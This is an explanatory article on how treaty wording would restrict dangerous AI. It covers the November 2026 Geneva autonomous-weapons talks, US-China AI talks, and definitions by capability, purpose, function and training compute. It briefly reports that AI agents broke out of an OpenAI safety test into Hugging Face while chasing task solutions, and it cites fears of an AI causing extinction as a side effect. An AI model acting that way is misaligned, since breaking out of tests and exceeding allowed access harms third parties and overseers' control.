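# Treaty language on restricting dangerous AI systems: scope, domestic use and retaliation clauses

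## Treaty clauses that set what is restricted, and where AI negotiations stand

In a restriction treaty, states promise not to make, keep or use something, or to do so only within limits. States have concluded such treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and on several kinds of conventional weapons. As of December 2026, no treaty restricts frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but governments are discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the United States and China have begun to talk about AI accidents. Researchers outside government have also published draft treaties. How much any of these texts would restrict depends heavily on its wording, sometimes on a single verb.

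### The parts of a treaty

Suppose some states agree that "no party shall use system X in war." This is a core obligation, a treaty's central promise, but it has very little effect on its own. The parties also need to define "system X" and "use", and they need a scope clause, which sets the systems, activities, actors and situations the treaty covers. Many treaties have no article titled "Scope". In this example, the obligation itself sets the scope by naming the actor ("party"), the activity ("use") and the situation ("war").

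Exceptions then exempt some cases, such as research on defences against X, for every party. A reservation is a statement a state makes on joining to exclude or change the effect of some provisions for itself alone, so two parties to the same treaty can have different duties.

Verification provisions let the parties check on each other through declarations, inspections or monitoring. Breach provisions set out how the other parties may respond when one breaks the treaty, from complaining to suspending it. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave, usually after a notice period (three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty). If a treaty lets a state prepare everything short of the prohibited act and then leave at short notice, the state has given up less than the core obligation suggests.

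### One sentence, several treaties

The clause "No party shall use system X in war" bans an army from using X in an armed conflict. The army may still build X, train with it and sell it. The interior ministry may use X on the country's own population in peacetime, and an intelligence agency may use it against a foreign network if no armed conflict is under way.

Without the words "in war", the clause reads "No party shall use system X." It then binds the police, the tax office and the intelligence agency as well as the army, in both peace and war. Building and stockpiling X remain lawful.

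Changing "use" to "develop" while keeping "in war" would let state laboratories work on X until a war begins, then require them to stop. Development mostly happens in peacetime, so a ban on development only makes sense without "in war". "No party shall develop system X" restricts laboratories and can be breached earlier than a ban on use, perhaps by years. But a state that already has X, or buys it, may still use it. This is why arms treaties tend to list several verbs: develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer and use.

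A ban that starts at development needs much more verification than a ban on use. Other states have some chance of seeing a weapon used in battle, but work inside a laboratory may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

### How a treaty reaches a company

None of these versions binds a company. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, normally by signing and then ratifying it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, a party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to carry out a treaty.

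A treaty restricts private developers through the laws that states pass to implement it. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes such laws compulsory. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the state to do, and must back the prohibition with criminal penalties. An AI treaty meant to cover private laboratories would need something similar, because a government bound only by "No party shall develop system X" could claim that it had developed nothing itself.

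Suppose a company trains X in a country that has joined such a treaty. If the government never passed the law, it is in breach. If it passed the law and prosecutes the company, it has probably kept its promise even though X exists. If the company was acting on the government's instructions, international law treats the work as the state's own. Other governments may at first be unable to tell these cases apart.

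All of this assumes that the text is legally binding. States also adopt political declarations, which may contain identical wording. Breaking a declaration harms a state's diplomatic relations, but it does not entitle other states to take countermeasures. Countermeasures are non-forcible breaches of a state's own obligations that international law permits in response to another state's breach. The main dispute in Geneva in November 2026 was whether to write a binding text at all.

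### Autonomous weapons: the Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states attach protocols on particular types of weapon. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 parties. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that 111 states have joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. For more than a decade, the parties have discussed autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Their Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November, had to decide what a group of government experts should do next.

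The conference told the group to write an instrument by consensus and to report in 2028. It left the instrument's legal status open, as the group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had done with the phrase "without prejudging its nature". The group is to recommend in its report whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters, and the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They also dropped the term "draft protocol". Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had circulated a mandate in October that asked for one by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. A protocol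 under this convention is binding on those who join, so keeping the term would have settled whether the result would be binding, which the conference left open.

| Mandate | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
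| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted text | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The outcome has Schialer's date and the American number of days. But it goes further than the 2023 mandate, which only required the experts to assemble "elements" of an instrument. They finished those in September 2026, and the conference endorsed them. The elements include keeping weapons under responsible human command, limiting the duration and area of an operation, and being able to switch a weapon off where feasible.

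A United States working paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, argues that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it at once without ratification. It adds that autonomous functions, properly used, may reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown new legal limits to be necessary. The point about revision is fair, since treaties change slowly. But the United States also proposed the slowest timetable, which fits badly with its argument about speed.

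Russia also opposed binding rules, though its influence on the final wording is harder to establish. Advocacy groups blamed it for most of the obstruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but the final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the opponents of binding measures.

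On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for negotiations with a deadline. They argued that states should settle the remaining disputes while negotiating instead of holding another round of discussion. More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported by the Turkish news site Anews. On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier the General Assembly had only asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 163 votes are best read as a measure of demand for talks, because voting to start negotiations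 does not commit a state to join the resulting treaty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, bans those that target people, and restricts the rest. It objects that the experts' elements mostly restate general principles of existing law. The Red Cross also noted that the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but is not in the agreed text.

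Under consensus, one objecting state can block a proposal, so the parties can agree only on what the most reluctant participant will accept. In November they could not even adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. The General Assembly decides by majority, and Stop Killer Robots has named it as another place to start negotiations. But a treaty written there would bind only the states that joined. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Russia, North Korea, China and the United States stay out, the treaty would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. Supporters of a treaty can cite the blinding-laser protocol as a precedent, but the CCW's parties adopted it before anyone had used such weapons. Activists report that armed drones able to strike on their own are already in use.

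Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument "is still open", Anews reported. The experts next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

### The United States and China

The talks between Washington and Beijing cover AI more broadly and have not produced any restrictions so far. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The two governments also agreed to set up an alert channel for urgent messages about dangerous AI incidents. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create the alert channel (The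 Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Even a warning channel depends on national law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher bar of grave damage to people, property or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. Agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Similar break-ins would call for a message under Triolo's trigger, but many of them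 might not meet Chan's.

The most striking news from Shenzhen is also the least documented. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC what they had agreed. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, gives his words, and read as treaty language they contain at least three different rules:

- Humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". This would cover a supply schedule as well as an air strike.
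- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Minor actions drop out, and nobody has said where major begins.
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This covers the start of an operation, and possibly nothing after it.

Under the last version, a drone that picks its own targets complies so long as a person ordered the offensive. "Involved" is also undefined, and could mean anything from choosing the target to pressing a button when a machine recommends it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

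The Chinese account differs from this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a remark that contains no military rule. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. By 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An unwritten agreement can legally bind states if they intend it to, but there is no public sign of that intention here, and no common text from which to read an obligation.

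Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Within days, however, he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. The statements are compatible if he opposes worldwide rules but would accept light ones agreed with Beijing alone, though he has not made that distinction himself.

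Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI risks, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. His tone was warmer than Trump's, but his request did not commit China to anything specific. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead". The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

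### Draft texts and the one AI convention

The only draft treaty clauses on frontier AI come from people outside government. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would put a worldwide cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a longer draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of such systems. No state has adopted either text. Governments did negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. It governs how parties use AI but does not limit how capable a system may become.

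## Defining dangerous systems by capability, purpose or function

A treaty can define a restricted system by what it can do (capability), what its owner wants it for (purpose) or the job it performs when it runs (function). A definition is too broad if it covers systems the parties never meant to restrict. It is easy to evade if a developer can avoid it with a small change, and it becomes outdated if technology changes and it no longer matches the systems that are dangerous.

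One product can serve as a test case. A company sells a general-purpose AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, for software testing. Customers point it at their own systems, and it breaks in and reports how, so that they can repair the flaw before a criminal finds it. The same agent could draft a contract or break into a hospital's network. A treaty on AI-run cyberattacks might cover any of the following:

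- an AI system capable of carrying out a cyberattack
- an AI system intended for carrying out cyberattacks
- an AI system that selects and attacks computer networks without a human's approval

A definition based on capability covers the testing agent. A definition based on purpose does not cover it, provided the company is honest about its business. Under a definition based on function, whether the agent is covered depends on how each customer runs it.

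### Capability

The version of MIRI's draft on the website If Anyone Builds It defines artificial superintelligence by capability, as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and direct the United States to seek international agreements against it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, gives two tests, and a system has to meet only one. The first covers AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second resembles MIRI's test but is easier to meet. It covers AI able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment" of humanity, so it would include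 a system that could leave people powerless without killing anyone.

The second test also counts "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment. Other governments would be unlikely to sign a treaty containing those words, and "undermining" would be vague even in an American statute. A system that wrote persuasive false news stories might undermine a government without threatening humanity.

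Over-reach is a bigger problem in the first test, which leaves open whether the standard is the average adult or the best specialist in each field, and how many fields make a broad range. Models already on sale write software, translate and pass professional exams, and a prosecutor could argue that they qualify. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, describes the test as whether a system "exceeds" human cognitive ability. That version would not cover human-level systems. The word "match" therefore determines whether the law bans the human-level AI that several companies are openly trying to build, or only systems that exceed human ability.

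A stricter standard can instead cover too few systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents MIRI's draft agreement, describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans "at all cognitive tasks". This works as a description, but as a legal test it would let a developer escape restriction by pointing to one task at which people still do better.

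Defining superintelligence by its power to destroy humanity avoids both faults, but then nobody can prove that a system meets the definition, because no inspector would run the conclusive test. There is also no system to examine until training ends, and by then the parties may already have built what they agreed to prevent. Inspectors could test lesser abilities, such as finding software flaws, and infer whether the system could destroy humanity, but a government under suspicion would dispute the inference.

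Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so their agreement sets a cautiously low limit on the size of training runs. The draft treaty uses a presumption to connect such limits to its definition of superintelligence. If someone develops AI without authorisation and breaches the limits, the parties must assume "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser then has to prove only the lack of authorisation and the breach. This is practical but deliberately too broad. A hospital group that trained an oversized model to read X-rays without authorisation would be treated as seeking superintelligence, and the definition gives it no way to rebut the charge.

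The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" makes the Sanders-Casar bill harder to evade. Developers usually train a model first and then teach it to refuse certain requests, or put filters around it. If the bill said only "exhibits", a company could claim that its model has no dangerous ability because the model refuses requests to use it. The longer wording lets a regulator consider what the model would do if someone removed the refusals. It also covers a model that the company deliberately left unfinished, if a customer could easily finish it.

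But what counts as "easily" changes over time. A modification that takes a national laboratory a month may take a student an afternoon two years later, so a model that was legal on release can become illegal without being changed. A developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cannot recall the copies. The bill would at least create a federal agency that could interpret "easily". Under a treaty without such a body, each party would interpret it for itself.

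The testing agent falls well short of MIRI's definition. It might meet the first Sanders-Casar test, but only because of its general competence, not because it can hack. The sponsors deal with hacking separately. Their new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and one of their two examples is "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". Removing that ability would ruin the testing agent as a product, since customers pay for it to find a way in. Authorisation is also not a property of the software, because the agent takes the same steps whether or not the network's owner has agreed. A developer could add a check that stops the agent from starting without proof of permission, but the regulator would then have to assess how easily a user could remove the check.

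### Purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban things according to what their holder intends to do with them. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Article I of the biological convention applies it in this order:

1. It opens with the prohibition: no party may ever develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep the things it goes on to name.
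2. It names an enormous class of things: microbial and other biological agents, and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production".
3. It ends by releasing whatever a party can justify, by type and by quantity, for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

A separate paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

An inspector can judge a stock by its type and quantity without having to determine the holder's intent. A hospital may keep small vials of botulinum toxin, because doctors use it to treat muscle spasms. A government that held several kilograms would have to explain the stock, and medical use could not account for that much.

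Article II of the chemical convention reaches the same result through a definition. It counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical), as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. A chemical is toxic if its action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, which raises separate problems inside a state's borders.

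Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) describes the Chemical Weapons Convention as covering only those toxic chemicals "designed to be used as weapons", but the treaty's own word is "intended". A design test would miss chlorine, which is not designed as a weapon and which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water. Under the treaty, chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when it is used to attack people. Investigators for the convention's inspectorate found that Syria's air force had done this by dropping a cylinder of it on a town.

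The criterion has also remained useful as science has advanced. The biological convention opened for signature a year before scientists produced the first genetically engineered bacteria, and states did not have to amend it because an engineered microbe is still a biological agent "whatever" its origin. The chemical convention lists specific chemicals, and the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, were not listed when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The agent still counted as a chemical weapon because it was toxic and had no permitted purpose.

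Human Rights Watch also argues that the purpose criterion protects peaceful work as well as banning hostile work. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives parties a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful ends. A purpose clause in an AI treaty would not restrict most of the industry, which should appeal to AI companies.

An inspector can infer much less from a general-purpose model than from a tank of nerve agent. The type of model is no guide, because the same file may be used to test software and to attack a power grid. Quantity is not much help either, because models can be copied at almost no cost and a company with thousands of customers has a good reason to run thousands of copies. The purpose can also change after the sale. A company may sincerely intend its agent for testing software, but a customer could use it to attack a rival without changing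 the software.

A developer's choice of training data, rewarded tasks and customers would still provide some evidence of intent. If an agent had been trained on a replica of a neighbouring country's railway signals, for example, its developer would struggle to explain it as a product for software firms. Most of this evidence is inside the laboratory, though, where other states cannot see it without the developer's help.

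Even with better inspection, the general purpose criterion would work only if someone had a hostile purpose. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents broke out of an OpenAI safety test and into Hugging Face because they were looking for the solutions to a task they had been set. On that account, no person intended the attack, so a ban on systems "intended for" cyberattacks would not have applied. Scher and colleagues worry about the same problem on a larger scale, since they think an AI pursuing some unrelated goal could cause human extinction as a side effect. The laboratories they want to stop describe their aims as peaceful and may well be sincere, so a purpose test would exempt them unless the treaty presumes a purpose, as MIRI's draft does.

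### The blinding-laser protocol and the design test

The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted by the parties to the CCW in 1995, defines the banned weapons by their design. It forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed", as their only combat function or as one of several, to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye behind corrective lenses. It also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone, but it does not forbid developing or making them.

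A design test depends on what the engineers built, whereas a purpose test depends on what the holder wants now. If a soldier blinds an enemy by pointing a laser rangefinder at his eyes, the ban in the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons does not apply, because nobody designed the rangefinder to blind. The protocol separately requires parties to take feasible precautions against such injuries. It also exempts blinding that happens incidentally in the legitimate military use of lasers.

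This narrow scope suited the subject because armed forces already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and would probably have refused a ban on every laser able to blind. Human Rights Watch reports that surgeons still use lasers on eyes and militaries still use them against equipment, despite earlier fears that a ban would interfere with other laser technology. It cites the protocol as proof that states can prohibit one application of an emerging dual-use technology without banning the rest, but acknowledges that blinding lasers are a narrower class than autonomous weapons.

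The precedent is even weaker for general-purpose AI. An expert can infer something about a laser's intended use from its wavelength and power. But the testing agent's developers trained it to solve problems in general, and the words "one of several functions" help only where engineers designed a machine for specific functions. A state that wanted an attack tool could buy the testing agent, leave its design unchanged and stay within the law.

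### Function: the CCW elements of September 2026

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A mine that a soldier sets off by remote control falls outside this definition, even if it contains the same explosive, because a human decides when it explodes. Although the wording includes a design test, the treaty defines mines by function, because it distinguishes them by how they are set off.

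Drafters also define autonomous weapons, as Anews puts it, by what they do and not by what they look like. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years on the wording, which it calls a characterisation. A July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), covered a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage a target without further human intervention. By December 2025 the group had changed this to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening in those tasks. Adding "identify" narrows the category a little, since a system now has to do all three tasks alone. "Combination" probably widens it, because the sensor, the software and the gun can be on separate vehicles.

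The group adopted its final text by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Shortly before, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read several understandings into the record. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, and that neither the purpose of a system's design nor its primary function matters. A drone with an autonomous mode is therefore an autonomous weapon even while a pilot steers it by hand. The group had considered proposals to define systems by purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Ireland had opposed adding "designed to", which it called another loophole, according to the same transcript.

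The definition lists functions, but it covers a system based on whether the system can perform them. It avoids most of the problems with the term "superintelligence" because the functions are narrow enough to test. For example, engineers can check on a test range whether a drone finds and strikes a target by itself.

The text excludes systems that attack a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. Without this exclusion, the characterisation might cover an ordinary guided missile that a pilot fires at a chosen ship. The exclusion does not apply when people set only general parameters. A drone therefore counts as an autonomous weapon if its operator tells it to find and hit any tank in the valley, but not if the operator sends it against three particular tanks on a road.

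Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets". Bangladesh argued that the chair's word order could let a system pick out individual targets within a broader category. In den Bosch, the chair, kept his word order and recorded that the phrase means a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined. Ireland, supporting a proposal by Brazil, objected that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. This seems right, and it suggests that a definition by function needs a time limit as well as a list of functions.

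The word "lethal" comes from the group's mandate, and several delegations were uneasy with it. Panama said that lethality has no basis in international humanitarian law, which also protects civilians from injury and civilian objects from damage. If the rules covered only lethal weapons, a government could claim that a drone that targets radar sets is not lethal and so is exempt. Drafters tried to prevent this in 2025. One version, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, defined lethal as having the capacity to cause death, and added that a non-fatal use did not take a weapon outside the category.

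South Korea still wanted to add "with lethal force" or similar words to the opening sentence. New Zealand feared that this would narrow the category or conflict with the later paragraph. The chair's understanding resolves most of this concern. If "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, a weapon able to kill remains covered even when it is used only to destroy equipment, though one that could never kill anyone is presumably excluded.

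**Human control.** The elements require human control and judgement so that the use of these weapons complies with international law applicable in armed conflict. States have not settled how much control is needed. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase sets no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control in every phase of use. Russia told the review conference's preparatory committee that states should choose their own forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States also sought flexibility on human judgement. If each state decides what control means, the requirement will restrict very little, however broad the definition is.

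The elements follow what diplomats call a two-tier approach, in which states ban some weapons in the category and regulate the others. In a later session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland called this the essential logic of the text. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty, speaking for the campaigners, called the structure a valuable framework. According to Yeni Şafak, Thöni, the president of the November conference, told reporters afterward that the experts' further work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

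The upper tier bans weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. States already may not use such weapons, so the ban mostly repeats existing law. The lower tier contains legal reviews, measures to reduce risk, and a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Human Rights Watch had proposed a much wider ban in 2020, covering systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and systems that select people as targets from data such as weight, heat or sound.

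The light duties help explain why 128 states could accept such a broad characterisation. If the text had banned everything it described, the states that build these weapons would have fought to narrow the description. The characterisation stayed broad, as the ICRC (2026) had urged before the session, but the rules attached to it became thinner in the last days. On 3 September In den Bosch dropped a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost its references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Engineers can measure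 at least some of the last four, so keeping them would have made the rules easier to check.

The same wording, applied to cyberattacks, would cover any agent that is capable of choosing a network and attacking it without human approval. That includes the testing agent, even when a customer approves every step. Replacing "is capable of" with "does" would exempt this supervised use, but it would also let a developer ship the agent with an approval requirement that anyone can switch off.

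A better dividing line might be whether the network's owner has consented, which depends on conduct rather than on the software. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that when an obligation governs the use of force rather than a particular kind of machine, drafters don't have to foresee every weapons technology. A clause against breaking into networks without the owner's consent would stay relevant for longer as technology changes, and it would allow the testing agent to remain on sale. But it would also let every government build such an agent and keep it ready for an attack.

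### Annexes that a technical body can amend

Treaties can keep a definition current by putting the details in an annex that is easier to change than the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three such lists, called schedules, which determine what parties must declare and what inspectors routinely check. A chemical that isn't on the schedules can still be banned, because the ban is set by the convention's general purpose criterion.

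A party that wants to change a schedule sends its proposal to the head of the treaty's inspectorate, who evaluates it. The Executive Council, a committee of member states, then makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change binds every party without ratification by any parliament. If a party objects, the matter goes to the conference of all the parties. Governments make the decisions, with advice from experts at several points in the process.

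Novichok agents were added to the schedules 27 months after the Salisbury attack of March 2018. The parties agreed to the change in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020. That is quick for a treaty, but AI developers may replace their best models several times over in such a period. The delay did little harm because the agents were illegal throughout. If an AI treaty defined dangerous systems only by listing them in an annex, a new kind of dangerous system would be unrestricted by the treaty while its members deliberated.

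MIRI's draft relies heavily on later adjustment. It leaves the exact definitions of AI chips and chip-making equipment to annexes, and it lets the parties and the treaty's agency further define what counts as a dangerous activity. Scher and colleagues also expect the training limits to change after the agreement takes effect, because a fixed limit becomes weaker every year as better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same amount of training.

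Amendable annexes also offer an answer to the American working paper of November 2026, which argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology changes. Governments can revise a binding treaty's annex in much the same way, and other states keep their legal remedies if one state breaks the treaty.

The main objection is that a legislature consents to a particular text when it ratifies a treaty, and a body abroad could later change what the country's companies may do. Scher and colleagues make this problem worse by letting a small number of parties modify the agreement. Its Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, which would allow quick decisions but leave every other member under limits set by two rivals. Experts can report what a model did in a test, but how much danger to accept is a political question, and calling the body technical would not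 stop governments from fighting over its membership.

A body that can update an annex could also weaken it. Under commercial pressure, it could raise a limit as quietly as it could lower one, and companies might treat anything not listed as permitted. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals offers a partial model. A two-thirds majority of its parties can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already listed, and the decision binds all parties, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state ratifies for itself. An AI treaty could similarly let the technical body tighten existing limits on its own after a notice period, but require a vote of all the parties to relax a limit or add a new category of system.

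For the testing agent, the treaty could ban attacks on networks without the owner's consent, and an annex could list the simulated break-ins used to decide whether an agent is dangerous enough to need a licence. The company could keep selling its product to customers it had checked. As models improved, the technical body could replace the simulations without renegotiating the ban.

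## Defining dangerous systems by training compute and hardware

Developers have to book chips before they train a model, so they know roughly how much compute it will need, whereas its capabilities can be tested only once it is finished. Both of the draft treaties on frontier AI therefore set limits on training compute, measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training.

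Compute works as a stand-in because more of it has generally improved performance, though "with occasional surprising leaps", as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) puts it. Compute is also easier to regulate than data or algorithms, for three reasons Ansari (2026) gives in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict chip sales, and engineers can count operations.

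A numerical limit also prevents some disputes about what a treaty means. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, so neither could later claim that a 300-kiloton test was allowed. They still argued about measurement, because the United States suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit and the seismic estimates were uncertain. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

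### From model size to FLOP

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. The formula ignores failed runs and some of the work on long texts. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

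Take two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024:

- With 8 billion parameters, C = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- With 70 billion parameters, C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI's draft does not restrict training runs below 10²² FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bans anything larger. The smaller model would need approval, so its developer would have to open its training code and data to inspection, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The larger model would be banned because its training compute is six times the 10²⁴ limit.

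The version of the draft on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is less strict about the smaller model. Its *Article IV* lets the developer go ahead if the treaty's agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. Under the other version, either of two rival governments can stop the training run by declining to sign.

Neither model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". Exceeding that level also has milder consequences, since the developer must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents but may still train and sell the model.

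The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets its threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would ban possessing and using systems above that threshold as well as developing them. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. The 2023 draft would ban all of them, while MIRI's draft would allow people to keep using them, since anyone can download copies of many, and would ban only further training of more than 10²³ FLOP.

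Governments writing their own laws have chosen much higher thresholds. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, South Korea's AI law and a framework from the Chinese standards committee TC260 both set the threshold for advanced systems at around 10²⁶ FLOP, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would use a similar one.

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence |
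| --- | --- | --- |
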